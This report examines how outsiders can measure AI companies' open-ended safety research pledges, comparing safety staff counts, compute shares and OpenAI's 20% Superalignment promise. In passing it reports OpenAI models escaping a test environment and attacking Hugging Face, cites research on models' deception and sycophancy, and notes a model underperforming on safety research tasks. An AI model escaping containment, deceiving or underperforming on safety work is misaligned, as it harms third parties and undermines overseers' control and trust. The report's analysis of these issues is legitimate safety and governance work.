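# Measuring the effort behind AI developers' open-ended safety research pledges

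## What an open-ended safety research pledge promises and what can be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Much of this research takes place inside the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public several times that they will do this research. Most of these promises are open-ended pledges, meaning they don't specify an amount, a deadline or a result.

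To judge whether a company is keeping such a pledge, an outsider would want to know its effort, meaning the people, computing power ("compute") and money it gives to safety research. Companies seldom publish those figures, so outsiders estimate effort from observable proxies, such as the number of safety staff, safety's share of compute, published papers, grants to outside researchers and released software tools. How much a proxy proves depends on both the proxy and the pledge's wording, since almost any figure is consistent with a vague enough pledge.

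### The wording of the pledges

The oldest pledge that companies still cite dates from July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the seventh as a commitment to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination and on protecting privacy. Under that heading, the companies "commit generally to" supporting their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), AI safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing risk proactively.

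The first commitment, which is mostly about red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), contains a second research promise. In it, the companies commit to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety" and give different examples, namely interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and robustness against misuse.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed which models the commitments cover but left both research clauses unchanged. The companies intend all the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force, but the pledge sets no deadline for doing any research.

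In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed a successor pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It keeps the research clause nearly intact, committing signatories "to prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". The clause no longer mentions bias or privacy, and it gives no other examples.

The research clause's position in the Seoul text matters more than the small change in its wording. The text has eight numbered commitments, and the seventh requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. The research clause is in an unnumbered opening paragraph that lists "current best practices", so on a plain reading the transparency duty does not cover it. That duty also has an exception for sensitive commercial information. Two of the numbered commitments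 do concern resources. Companies will "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and they will assign "sufficient resources" to internal accountability. Neither commitment includes a figure, and each company decides for itself what is sufficient. A dated commitment was possible, since the same text gives companies until the following summit in France to publish a safety framework.

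Both sets of promises still stand, at least on paper. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed" to what it had agreed at earlier summits, and in June 2026 it was still citing the White House commitments as something frontier developers had adopted. No newer agreement has replaced the research clauses. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but the four layers described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) are all controls and audits. Even the outside auditors the accord calls for would check whether a company's monitoring works, not how much research the company does.

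Current company statements also describe safety research without quantifying it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "will continue pursuing technical solutions to alignment and monitoring". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so the subject is at least more specific than in the White House text. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists research on AI safety and interpretability among the public-benefit work the company does in-house. It gives no figure for that research, but it does specify that 5% of the company's stock goes to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

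Some safety research pledges include numbers. OpenAI once promised a single safety team 20% of its compute. Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). An outsider can at least ask in year three whether roughly $150 million of that has arrived, but has no comparable question to ask about a pledge to "prioritize research".

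Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found that the commitments lack "decidable criteria" for telling whether a company has done enough. They had to supply their own, and for safety research they used a single yes-or-no question, whether the company advances it. They also note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything. A company could therefore do a great deal of safety research without disclosing it and still keep its commitments.

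The pledge on bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) has the same problem. A year after the first signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that its language was loose enough for a very weak scheme to comply. By the same standard, a company that publishes one safety paper a year has arguably kept its research pledge, and research effort is harder to check than a bug bounty, which is visible and has published rules.

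### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The inputs to safety research are people, compute and money. Its outputs include papers, software, test methods and unpublished internal findings. These outputs may lead to the intended outcome, which is that AI systems cause less harm than they otherwise would have.

A pledge to prioritise or invest in research is a promise about what a company puts in, not what the research produces. Research can fail despite real effort, so a company whose team of two hundred spends three years on an approach that turns out not to work has still kept its pledge. Nor does a useful result show that a company prioritised the research, since two people may produce one with an afternoon of spare compute.

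Outcomes are an even worse guide to effort. An absence of disasters is compatible with strenuous safety work or none, and estimating how resources affect risk requires substantial assumptions about the world. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit. In its economic model, a lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes models more able), and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later danger. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If full speed carries a 25% chance, the shift lowers it to 14%. The same reduction in customers' compute therefore lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, and an observer could not tell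 from a company's accounts which case applies.

The remaining measure is outputs, which outsiders use mainly because companies publish papers but not staffing plans. Estimating staff from papers requires knowing how many papers each researcher produces per year, and that rate differs between companies and changes over time. A company that starts keeping its findings secret will publish less with the same effort, and one that uses AI systems to do research may publish more with fewer people. Lehane wrote that AI agents can already perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that OpenAI aims to build automated researchers for alignment as well as for capabilities. If that plan succeeds, a good part of safety effort will move from staff to compute, and staff counts will leave out that part.

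### Amount, share and change

Even when all the inputs are known, effort can be measured in more than one way. If a company grows from 500 to 2,000 employees in two years while its safety research staff grows from 50 to 100, its absolute effort has doubled, but the share of employees doing safety research has fallen from 10% to 5%.

The company's press office would quote the first figure and its critics the second, and both would be right. The company could also report safety researchers as a share of research staff. Suppose most of the new employees work in sales, and research staff grew only from 250 to 400. Safety researchers then rose from 20% of research staff to 25%, so switching the denominator from all staff to research staff turns a halving into a rise. Compute has the same ambiguity, because under Gan's three-way split, safety research can be measured as a share of all compute or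 only of research compute. If a lab takes the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, the amount left for capability research does not change.

The right figure to measure depends on the verb in the company's promise. To "prioritize" safety research is to rank it above other work, so the natural test is its share of resources or, better, what happens when safety research and a product launch need the same chips. "Invest" suggests an absolute amount. A company can keep a promise to "continue", the verb in Lehane's statement, without increasing either the amount or the share, and even if the share shrinks.

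The absolute amount of safety research matters if a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve. If it takes a hundred good researchers, a hundred will do whether the company employs five hundred people or fifty thousand. The share of a company's effort that goes to safety matters if the work needed grows with the pace of capability research, as it would if every new generation of models brought new faults. Nobody has settled which of these is closer to the truth, and it probably varies by problem. An honest estimate of effort includes both the amount and the share, and specifies the total used to calculate the share.

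Change over time is also hard to attribute to a pledge, because the company might have made the same changes anyway. A firm that was already doubling its safety staff every two years and continued to do so after signing has kept its pledge, but the pledge changed nothing. Detecting an effect requires a figure from before the signing, and such figures are even rarer. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had changed their conduct because of it. The 2023 commitments do not require such a report.

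### Which research counts as safety

People disagree on what counts as safety research, although all of this assumes they agree. In the narrow sense, it is work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, including alignment. The broad sense also includes work on bias, privacy, reliability, content moderation and product safeguards. Companies tend to use the broad sense. OpenAI has described safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which excludes very little. When the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, asked Amazon about its voluntary commitments, Amazon listed eight dimensions of responsible AI, including safety, fairness and transparency.

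The White House text tends to support the same reading. It uses the phrase "societal risks" in three of the eight commitments, and each time the examples are bias, discrimination, fairness or privacy. Its list of dangers for red-teaming puts biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves in separate entries from societal risks. By that usage, the seventh commitment covers research on bias and privacy, and a company could keep it by funding a fairness group and a privacy group without doing any alignment work.

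A fair objection to this reading is that the explanation under the seventh commitment mentions AI safety research, and the first commitment asks for work on interpretability and on robustness against misuse. Robustness work is narrow safety research by any definition, so a company that signed the whole document owes at least some. It still does not owe alignment research, a term the document never uses. Interpretability comes closest, but a company may study how its model reaches an answer simply to fix a product.

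The choice of definition can reverse a finding. If 20 of the invented company's original 50 safety researchers did narrow safety research, and 15 of the later 100 do, then its broad safety staff doubled while its narrow safety staff fell by a quarter. The choice of definition also leaves room for relabelling, which means reclassifying existing work under a rewarded heading without doing more of it. A company can do this without being cynical, because a lot of the work serves two purposes. Anthropic wrote that its in-house public-benefit activities, including safety research, also have "for-profit value". Two careful accountants could disagree about whether an engineer who makes a model harder to trick is doing safety research or product development.

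### The five proxies

Staff and compute measure the inputs to a developer's safety research, and papers and tools measure its outputs. Grants are also an input, but to research done by others.

| Proxy | What it counts | Who can observe it | Most obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | People whose main work is safety research | The company exactly; outsiders roughly, from job titles, profiles and author lists | A title does not show what someone works on |
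| Share of compute | Chips or chip-hours for safety research, against a stated total | The company, and any outside assessor it lets in | Outsiders can hardly ever check it |
| Published papers | Safety papers with company authors | Anyone | Misses unpublished work and counts a minor paper the same as a major one |
| Grants and access | Money, compute or model access for outside researchers | The company and the recipients; the public if either announces it | Leaves out the company's own research |
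| Released tools | Safety software, datasets and tests that others can use | Anyone | A release may have taken two years or a weekend |

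## Counting safety staff

Published estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, all made within eight months of each other, range from about 15 to about 200. Outsiders have counted safety staff at OpenAI more often than at most other companies, so its figures are useful for examining what a staff count measures.

### The published counts

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat also gives reported figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, and says Olson did not disclose her method or define "safety role".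 If her total includes those two figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them.

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (Field, 2026) lists the teams he described. The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), and the preparedness team handles the company's framework for severe risks. The alignment team helps train models to follow human values. The model policy team writes the "model spec", a document on how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. Kolter's figure matches the March figure in Mentat's summary, but this is weak confirmation because the March figure may also have come from the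 company, in which case both report the same count.

The low estimates come from an attempt to count the whole field. *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022) first gave OpenAI and DeepMind five researchers each, which the author later raised to ten each. The same author's September 2025 update gave 15 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind, 40 for Anthropic and 5 for Meta, out of roughly 620 worldwide. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. A separate list of non-technical staff, mostly in policy and governance, had ten more people each at OpenAI and DeepMind.

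To make the 2025 list, the author used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many staff they had. For some, the author also read their research agendas and published work and judged how many people it would take to produce them. The author counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

Readers criticised the list for both undercounting and overcounting. An academic who works on technical safety argued that it in effect counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many researchers elsewhere. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. Another was surprised to see so few at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author conceded that those figures might be too low, since the companies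 had grown fast and many other employees work on safety some of the time. The list also mistakenly includes the research group Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

An older account comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, meaning the safety of future systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that by August only about 16 remained. The article names ten people who had left, including both heads of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved that May, so readers can check most of the fall of 14 by name. The figure of 16 is harder to check because Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave it. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI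 replied that it was proud of its record on safety and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

| Date of estimate | Safety staff at OpenAI | Who gave the figure | What the figure covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5, later 10 | *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* | Technical safety researchers | Outsider's estimate, revised after publication |
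| August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman | People working on AGI safety | Former insider's recollection |
| September 2025 | 15, plus 10 in governance | The 2022 author's update | Full-time technical safety teams | Websites, research agendas and publications |
| March 2026 | About 200 | Mentat, summarising Olson | Undefined safety roles | Undisclosed |
| May 2026 | About 200 | Kolter, in Field | All the safety teams he listed | Board member's testimony |

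### Why the OpenAI estimates differ

The 2026 figure is about thirteen times the 2025 one. The eight months between them explain only a little of the difference. The 2025 update found that the number of technical safety staff worldwide was growing by 21% a year, and at that rate 15 people in September would have become 17 by May. OpenAI was probably hiring faster. The technology analyst Ben Evans (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. But even if its safety research staff had doubled to 30 in those eight months, 200 would still be nearly seven times as many.

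Method probably explains more. The 2022 figure for OpenAI was doubled in an edit, presumably because of a better guess and not a burst of hiring, so it seems quite possible for an outsider working from public material to be wrong by a factor of two. But the 2025 estimate of 15 is very close to Kokotajlo's 16, although one came from reading websites and the other from memory. This is some evidence that the number of people doing narrow safety research at OpenAI was in the teens in those years. The evidence isn't strong, because a year of hiring and resignations separates the two figures, and the Fortune article could have influenced the later one.

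If staff doubled and the count of 15 missed half the people, the figure rises to 60. The remaining gap, a factor of more than three, most likely comes from different definitions of safety staff. Kolter's list includes people who build guardrails, write policy for models and carry out investigations. Much of this work is broad safety research at most, and some may not be research at all, whereas the 2025 figure covers only technical research. Kolter gave no sizes for the separate teams, at least in Field's account, so his testimony doesn't show how many of the 200 people do alignment research. Knowing the sizes of the five teams would settle most of the disagreement.

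Olson's count is also higher for the other companies, but by less. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, the 2025 list has 70 people, while Olson's total of 373 leaves about 170 after subtracting the 200 at OpenAI. That is 2.4 times as many, compared with 13 times at OpenAI. The 2025 list may omit an unusually large number of people at OpenAI, or the figure of 200 may reflect a broader idea of safety than the figures for the other two companies, in which case the 373 adds up different kinds of work. Either way, it would be rash to use these numbers to rank the companies.

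The share also depends on which estimate is used. Out of 4,500 employees, 200 safety staff would be 4.4% and 15 would be 0.3%. If OpenAI grew to 8,000 employees, it would need about 355 safety staff to keep the 4.4% share, and with 200 the share would fall to 2.5%. According to Ben Evans, the planned hiring was across every function, so some of it may well have gone to safety. Mentat points out that the four companies' average of 3.4% also hides the difference between a department of 200 and a team of two or three.

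### Who belongs in the count

Part-time contributors cause the largest ambiguity. A company with 20 full-time safety researchers and 100 other employees who each spend one day a week on safety could honestly report 20 safety staff by job title, 40 by full-time equivalents, or 120 by counting everyone who contributes. Outsiders can usually find only the 20, because employees' profiles seldom mention part-time safety work.

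Engineers who support a safety team are also easy to miss. An engineer who maintains the software on which alignment researchers train their test models may spend all week supporting safety research under the title "infrastructure engineer". A company that places such engineers inside its safety team will look more committed than one that keeps them in a central department, even if both give safety the same help. Counts can also be too high, because a member of a team called "safety systems" may spend months adjusting a filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. This helps customers, but it is closer to product work than to research on preventing accidents.

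Whether to count policy and moderation staff depends on the pledge. Moderators count toward the White House research commitment because it also covers trust and safety teams, but they don't count toward a promise to work on alignment. A company that cites the same total for both is therefore miscounting the staff for one of them.

Headcounts also give a new graduate the same weight as the head of a department. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four departures from that summer: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had earlier led a team called mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Four people are 2% of a headcount of 200, and it is unclear whether all four were included in the 200. Achiam alone had spent nine years on safety research at the company.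 Still, senior departures do not show that a company has given up on safety work. OpenAI's heads of revenue and operations left in the same wave, and one of Axios' sources described the departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

The number of safety staff can stay the same despite high turnover. If 60 of 200 people leave in a year and the company hires 60 replacements, the total is still 200, but 30% of the staff are new and some of the research has probably stopped. OpenAI has changed its head of safety systems twice since 2024. Lilian Weng left that November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, and her successor, Heidecke, left in July 2026. Kokotajlo could report a fall because he was following a specific group of people. In a company-wide total, new hires in guardrails or policy could have offset those 14 departures.

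Following named people also has a drawback, because a loss to one company may not be a loss to the field. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. His move lowered OpenAI's count by one and raised Anthropic's by one, leaving the combined total unchanged. That total can't be used to judge whether OpenAI kept its own pledge.

A count also doesn't measure how freely the remaining staff can work. In October 2026 OpenAI fired safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covered the company's defence. The staff count would be the same whoever is right. If the researchers are right, the harm to safety work is much greater than the few vacancies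 suggest, but if OpenAI is right, it may be no greater.

### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI rearranged its safety teams several times in 2026, and each change would have affected a count based on team names. The first change was small. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Seven people are 3.5% of 200 but almost half of 15, so whether the change looks trivial or alarming depends on the baseline. It may also not have affected research, since the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and Platformer's description doesn't specify how much of that work was research. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* described the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which would make its closure more serious.

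OpenAI made a larger change in July. In a memo seen by WIRED (Zeff, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

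The third change is in dispute. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and then added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all under Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

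Both sides describe an arrangement in which senior people are responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. The quoted reply does not mention a head of preparedness, although Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI had hired one earlier in the year.

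This makes it hard to count safety staff by team, because the count could change even if everyone were doing the same work as in June. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 200 worked on preparedness. An outsider who accepted the Financial Times' account and excluded the team would report 180, while one who accepted OpenAI's would report 200. A more generous outsider might count everyone under a vice-president of "research and safety" and report many hundreds.

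The reorganisation may well have changed the amount of safety work, but the organisation chart can't show whether it rose or fell. Mark Chen defended the merger by arguing that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration" between research, safety and model development. The argument has some merit, because a researcher who joins a project early can change how the company trains a model, whereas one who sees it a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay.

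Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. The merger also makes priorities harder to observe. When safety and research had separate heads, disputes over staff or chips were between departments, and the public sometimes heard about them. An executive who runs both can settle these disputes privately. That leaves less evidence of whether a pledge to "prioritize" safety research is being kept, even if the executive always decides in favour of safety.

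A company can also keep its safety staff constant, or even increase it, while each model gets less attention, if it releases models more often. If 50 people test five models a year, each model gets the equivalent of ten people's work for a year. If they test ten models, each gets half as much. Mark Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had become much shorter. To find out whether OpenAI's models got less attention, an outsider would need to know how the transferred people spent their weeks before and after July, and how many launches they had to cover.

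### Headcount when AI agents do research

Staff counts leave out any research that AI agents do, and agents can already do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

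The study compared the agents with 28 people's ideas, not with their judgement about what to work on, so it doesn't show that the agents were equivalent to 28 members of staff. The failures were also well characterised, as the title puts it, so an agent could try a method, measure the result and try again. In much safety research, someone first has to notice a failure that nobody has described and find a way to measure it. For now, the study supports the fairly limited conclusion that, on problems with a clear score, a few people with many agents may do what used to take a much larger team.

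Once researchers use AI agents, safety headcounts are no longer reliable for comparing effort over time. A company that had 100 safety researchers in 2024 and has 100 in 2026 may be doing several times as much research, or the same amount, depending on how many agents they run and on which problems. A company could even increase its safety effort while reducing its safety staff, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from an ordinary cut that the company justified by pointing to its agents.

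Safety's share of research staff can also mislead, because capability researchers use agents too and may run more of them. In a laboratory with 50 safety researchers and 450 capability researchers, safety has 10% of the research staff. If each safety researcher runs five agents and each capability researcher runs twenty, safety has 250 of the 9,250 agents, or 2.7%, which the staff figures would not show.

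Agents may also be less useful for safety research than for other work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, a weekly review of AI news, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model underperforms on safety research tasks. If the same agent does worse work for the safety team than for other teams, equal numbers of agents do not mean equal effort in any useful sense, and a company would have to give the safety team more agents for it to keep up. The number of agents a team can run depends on how many chips it gets, which job titles and staff profiles don't show.

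## The share of computing power given to safety

AI researchers run short of chips more often than any other input. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute has been scarce inside the company for many years. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's most intense conversations are about how to divide it. Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they try it on real models, and every trial uses chips that another team also wanted.

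AI agents add to the demand for computing power because they run on the same chips. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. For every working day of human labour, the organisation used 3.1 working days of agent labour.

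The share of computing power a company gives to safety research is, in principle, a revealing proxy for its effort. A company can hire ten safety researchers without taking anyone from another team, but it has a fixed number of chips on any given day, and a chip running a safety experiment can't also be used to train the next model or serve customers.

Outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips among its teams. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers use, drawing on power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. These sources help estimate how many chips a company has, but they don't show which teams use them.

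Outsiders can't estimate what fraction of a laboratory's computing power goes to safety without knowing the total, which is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had computing capacity equal to between about 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips ("H100-equivalents") at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other businesses.

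### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute on July 5, 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The promise included a figure and a time limit, unlike an open-ended pledge. People still disagree about what OpenAI promised and whether it delivered.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. The opening announces the new team and dedicates 20% of the compute "we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Later, the company dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute.

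Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the promise in two interviews that summer. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that "secured" meant the compute OpenAI could already use plus what it had on order. The company chose 20% because that was enough to show it was serious, while a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether it could still train leading models. The team then had about 20 people. When Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested that this might give it the most compute per person anywhere, Leike said that was the wrong way to look at it, because the compute was for solving the problem and another team that was good at running things at scale might end up using much of it.

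Leike told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" of getting still more compute if the team had a good plan for it. He resigned ten months after the announcement, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

A few days later, Fortune published the fullest account of what had happened, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023,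 when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to the article. Leike's public resignation posts support the general claim of a shortage but don't include a percentage. The refusals are also weaker evidence than they sound, because if compute is as scarce at OpenAI as Brockman described, executives must turn down other teams too. Kahn did not report how often they did, so the refusals don't show whether the safety team was treated worse than other teams.

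In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if so, how. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered yes, so the letter's only request for a number did not apply.

In its reply, OpenAI wrote that the commitment covered at least 20% of the resources it "had secured", over a "multi-year period", and had always applied to safety efforts across the company. NDTV (2024) reported that Altman then described it on social media as committing at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Altman did not mention that the percentage applied only to compute secured by July 2023.

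OpenAI had a point about the team. Its original announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin much the same long before anyone complained. The change from superintelligence alignment to "safety efforts" is harder to defend. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products, misuse, bias and disinformation. If all of that counts toward the 20%, the company can keep its promise partly with work it was already doing. Broadening the commitment in this way is a form of relabelling, whether or not anyone intended it.

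The only published figure for what the team received came two years later. Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation puts it at around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. That fits what Kahn's sources said. The figure doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise, since it covers one team and the promise allowed for several. The summary also omits OpenAI's total computing power and the date of the measurement, which are both needed to interpret the percentage.

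The four years of OpenAI's pledge don't end until July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under that last schedule, 1–2% in the first year would have been on plan. Such a schedule would have been strange for a company that was refusing requests from the team it had set up to lead the work, but OpenAI's announcement did not rule it out.

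### What 20% could mean over four years

The possible readings differ more than they first appear to because OpenAI's total compute was growing fast. For illustration, if OpenAI's mid-2023 capacity is set at 100 units and the total triples every year, it would be 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
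|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of mid-2023 capacity, held throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of mid-2023 capacity each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If OpenAI gives safety 20% of each year's total, safety gets 800 of the 4,000 units over the four years. If it sets aside a fifth of its mid-2023 chips for safety work throughout, safety gets 20 units a year, or 80 in all. If it promised only a fixed amount of computation, equal to a fifth of what its mid-2023 capacity could provide in one year, and spreads that evenly over the four years, safety gets 5 units a year, or 20 in all, which is one-fortieth of the first amount.

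The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so it did not commit the company to 20% of each year's total. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as new compute arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went. Many people nonetheless understood the pledge as a share of each year's total. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to the project, and the senators' question also left out "secured to date". Altman's 2024 post did not correct this impression.

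Setting aside a fifth of the mid-2023 chips seems the more natural of the two remaining readings, since compute that a company has "secured" is normally a set of machines, not a quantity of arithmetic. Doing so would also have left safety researchers with ageing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s. If a team has 2% of a company's chips, all of them H100s, and everyone else has GB200s, the team has only about 0.8% of the computing power.

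Purchase orders complicate this calculation. If OpenAI had already ordered enough chips in July 2023 to triple its capacity, and they arrived a year later, a fifth of everything "secured" would be 20 units in the first year and 60 in each later year. Safety's share would then be 20%, 20%, 6.7% and 2.2%, or 5% over the four years. Outsiders can't calculate the share properly unless OpenAI publishes the size of its orders.

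A yearly tripling roughly matches the growth in OpenAI's electricity use. The company has disclosed capacity of roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so computing capacity grew faster than electricity use. Epoch AI's central estimates are 103,000 H100-equivalents, then 386,000, then 1.74 million, which is about a quadrupling each year. At that rate, a fifth of the mid-2023 capacity shrinks to 5% of the total in the second year, 1.25% in the third and 0.3% in the fourth.

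These are estimates, and the growth rate depends on how one measures compute. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Its alternative method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives a similar figure for 2025 but a higher one for 2024, which implies that compute grew a little more than threefold over the year. The spending grew by a factor of 2.4, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed amount of safety compute would become a small share of the total within four years.

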